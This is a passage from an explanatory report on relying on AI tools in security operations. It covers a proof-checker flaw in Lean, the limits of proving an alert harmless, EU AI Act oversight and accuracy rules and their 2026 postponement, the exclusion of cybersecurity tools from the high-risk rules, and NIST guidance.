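Finally, the checker can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company got Lean, another proof checker, to accept a very short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians over 350 years to prove. Lean had two ways of calculating part of a text. For an impossibly distant position, one gave an empty text and the other gave the whole text. These results contradicted each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

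The fault was outside the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs. Lean's developers fixed part of it within about three hours and the rest within five days. The trick worked only because the proof used an optional shortcut that also relies on Lean's compiler. A command that lists a proof's assumptions would have revealed the shortcut, so anyone who receives an important proof should look at its assumptions as well as the checker's result. They can also run the proof through a second, independently written checker.

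### Why nobody can prove that an alert is harmless

A proof needs a statement that a mathematician can define completely. "This program never reads outside its memory" qualifies because it concerns only the program and the machine. But whether a login is harmless depends on who typed the password and why, which the login record may not show.

Suppose an administrator logs in at 2 a.m. and copies a database for a backup. On another night, a thief with the administrator's password does the same thing. If the two nights leave identical records, any method that uses only those records will judge both logins the same way and be wrong about one. The records alone therefore cannot prove that the first login was harmless. More evidence, such as the administrator confirming the backup by phone, can make it less likely that the login was an attack, but each new piece of evidence also depends on something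 an intruder might fake.

A team can sometimes prove that the software around the model obeys certain limits. Canale's system sent every alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more to an analyst, and its programmers could in principle prove that it always does so, whatever the model outputs. They could also prove that an assistant has no way to disconnect a payment server. These guarantees would hold even if an attacker manipulated the model. The proofs would not show that the risk scores were right or that the alerts the model closed were harmless, so the team would still have to measure the model's errors by testing and sampling.

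### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some of this evidence from providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which are those it lists or describes as posing serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Two of the Act's articles deal directly with reliance.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse its decisions and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

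Awareness alone may not achieve much, since even the cognitive forcing that Buçinca and colleagues tested reduced over-reliance without ending it. A provider could respond to Article 14 with a warning in the manual, but providing a way to check cases while the AI's verdict is hidden would probably do far more good. The article also leaves the deploying organisation with a problem like the one at Kenwood, where a correct decision to cancel an alert did not reach everyone who might act on it.

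Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must use the instructions to state the level of accuracy and how they measured it. They must also protect the system against attacks such as false training data and inputs designed to fool the model. For systems that keep learning, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later ones. A triage tool that learns from alerts that analysts closed on its advice would have this problem.

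The article sets no minimum accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the delay as one reason complying had become harder than expected.

The amendment postponed both articles. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

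| Type of high-risk system | New start date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original date. It also weakened a duty that applies beyond high-risk systems. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure their staff understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

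### Most security tools fall outside the high-risk rules

Even after December 2027, Articles 14 and 15 will not cover most of the tools in a SOC. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supplies. But according to Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components.

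The European Commission takes the same view in non-binding draft guidelines from May 2026. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Commission distinguishes a "safety component" from a "cybersecurity component". An AI system that shuts a valve when water pressure gets too high could be high-risk. One that only looks for intruders in the water company's network would not be high-risk under this category, even though an intruder it missed might open the same valve.

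The distinction is practical because security vendors have to update their tools quickly and the high-risk rules would add work. But it depends on a tool's purpose rather than on how much harm its failure could cause. The 2026 amendment also relies on purpose. Under its explanation of a safety component, an AI system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

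The exclusion does not cover every AI security tool. A tool that monitors employees' behaviour to find insider threats might count as high-risk because the Act separately lists some systems for monitoring workers. AI inside a regulated product can also be high-risk. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission classed AI-based cybersecurity components of internet-connected devices as high-risk. The amendment has since narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a manufacturer would need to check whether that classification still applies to its device.

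Buyers of an ordinary phishing filter or triage agent who want the protections of Articles 14 and 15 will have to put them in the contract. They could require the vendor to report recall and false-positive rates for each major version, give notice before replacing the model, and let customers delay an update.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) as voluntary guidance on AI in general. It advises organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable before deploying it, document where the test results may not apply and keep monitoring the system in use. A SOC could do this by running a trial on past alerts, keeping a written list of untested attack types and regularly checking closed alerts.

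People can also rely on AI too little. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists algorithm aversion as a risk alongside automation bias and over-reliance. The AI Act's article on human oversight mentions only the risk of relying too much. NIST's broader list is more useful for a SOC, which can miss attacks by relying on AI too much or too little.

In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers protecting AI systems from attack, using AI for cyber defence and defending against attackers who use AI. The draft follows the structure of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already use to plan their security work, so a SOC can consider an AI tool alongside its other defences.

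None of these documents sets an acceptable rate of missed attacks, and no single number would suit both a school and a bank.
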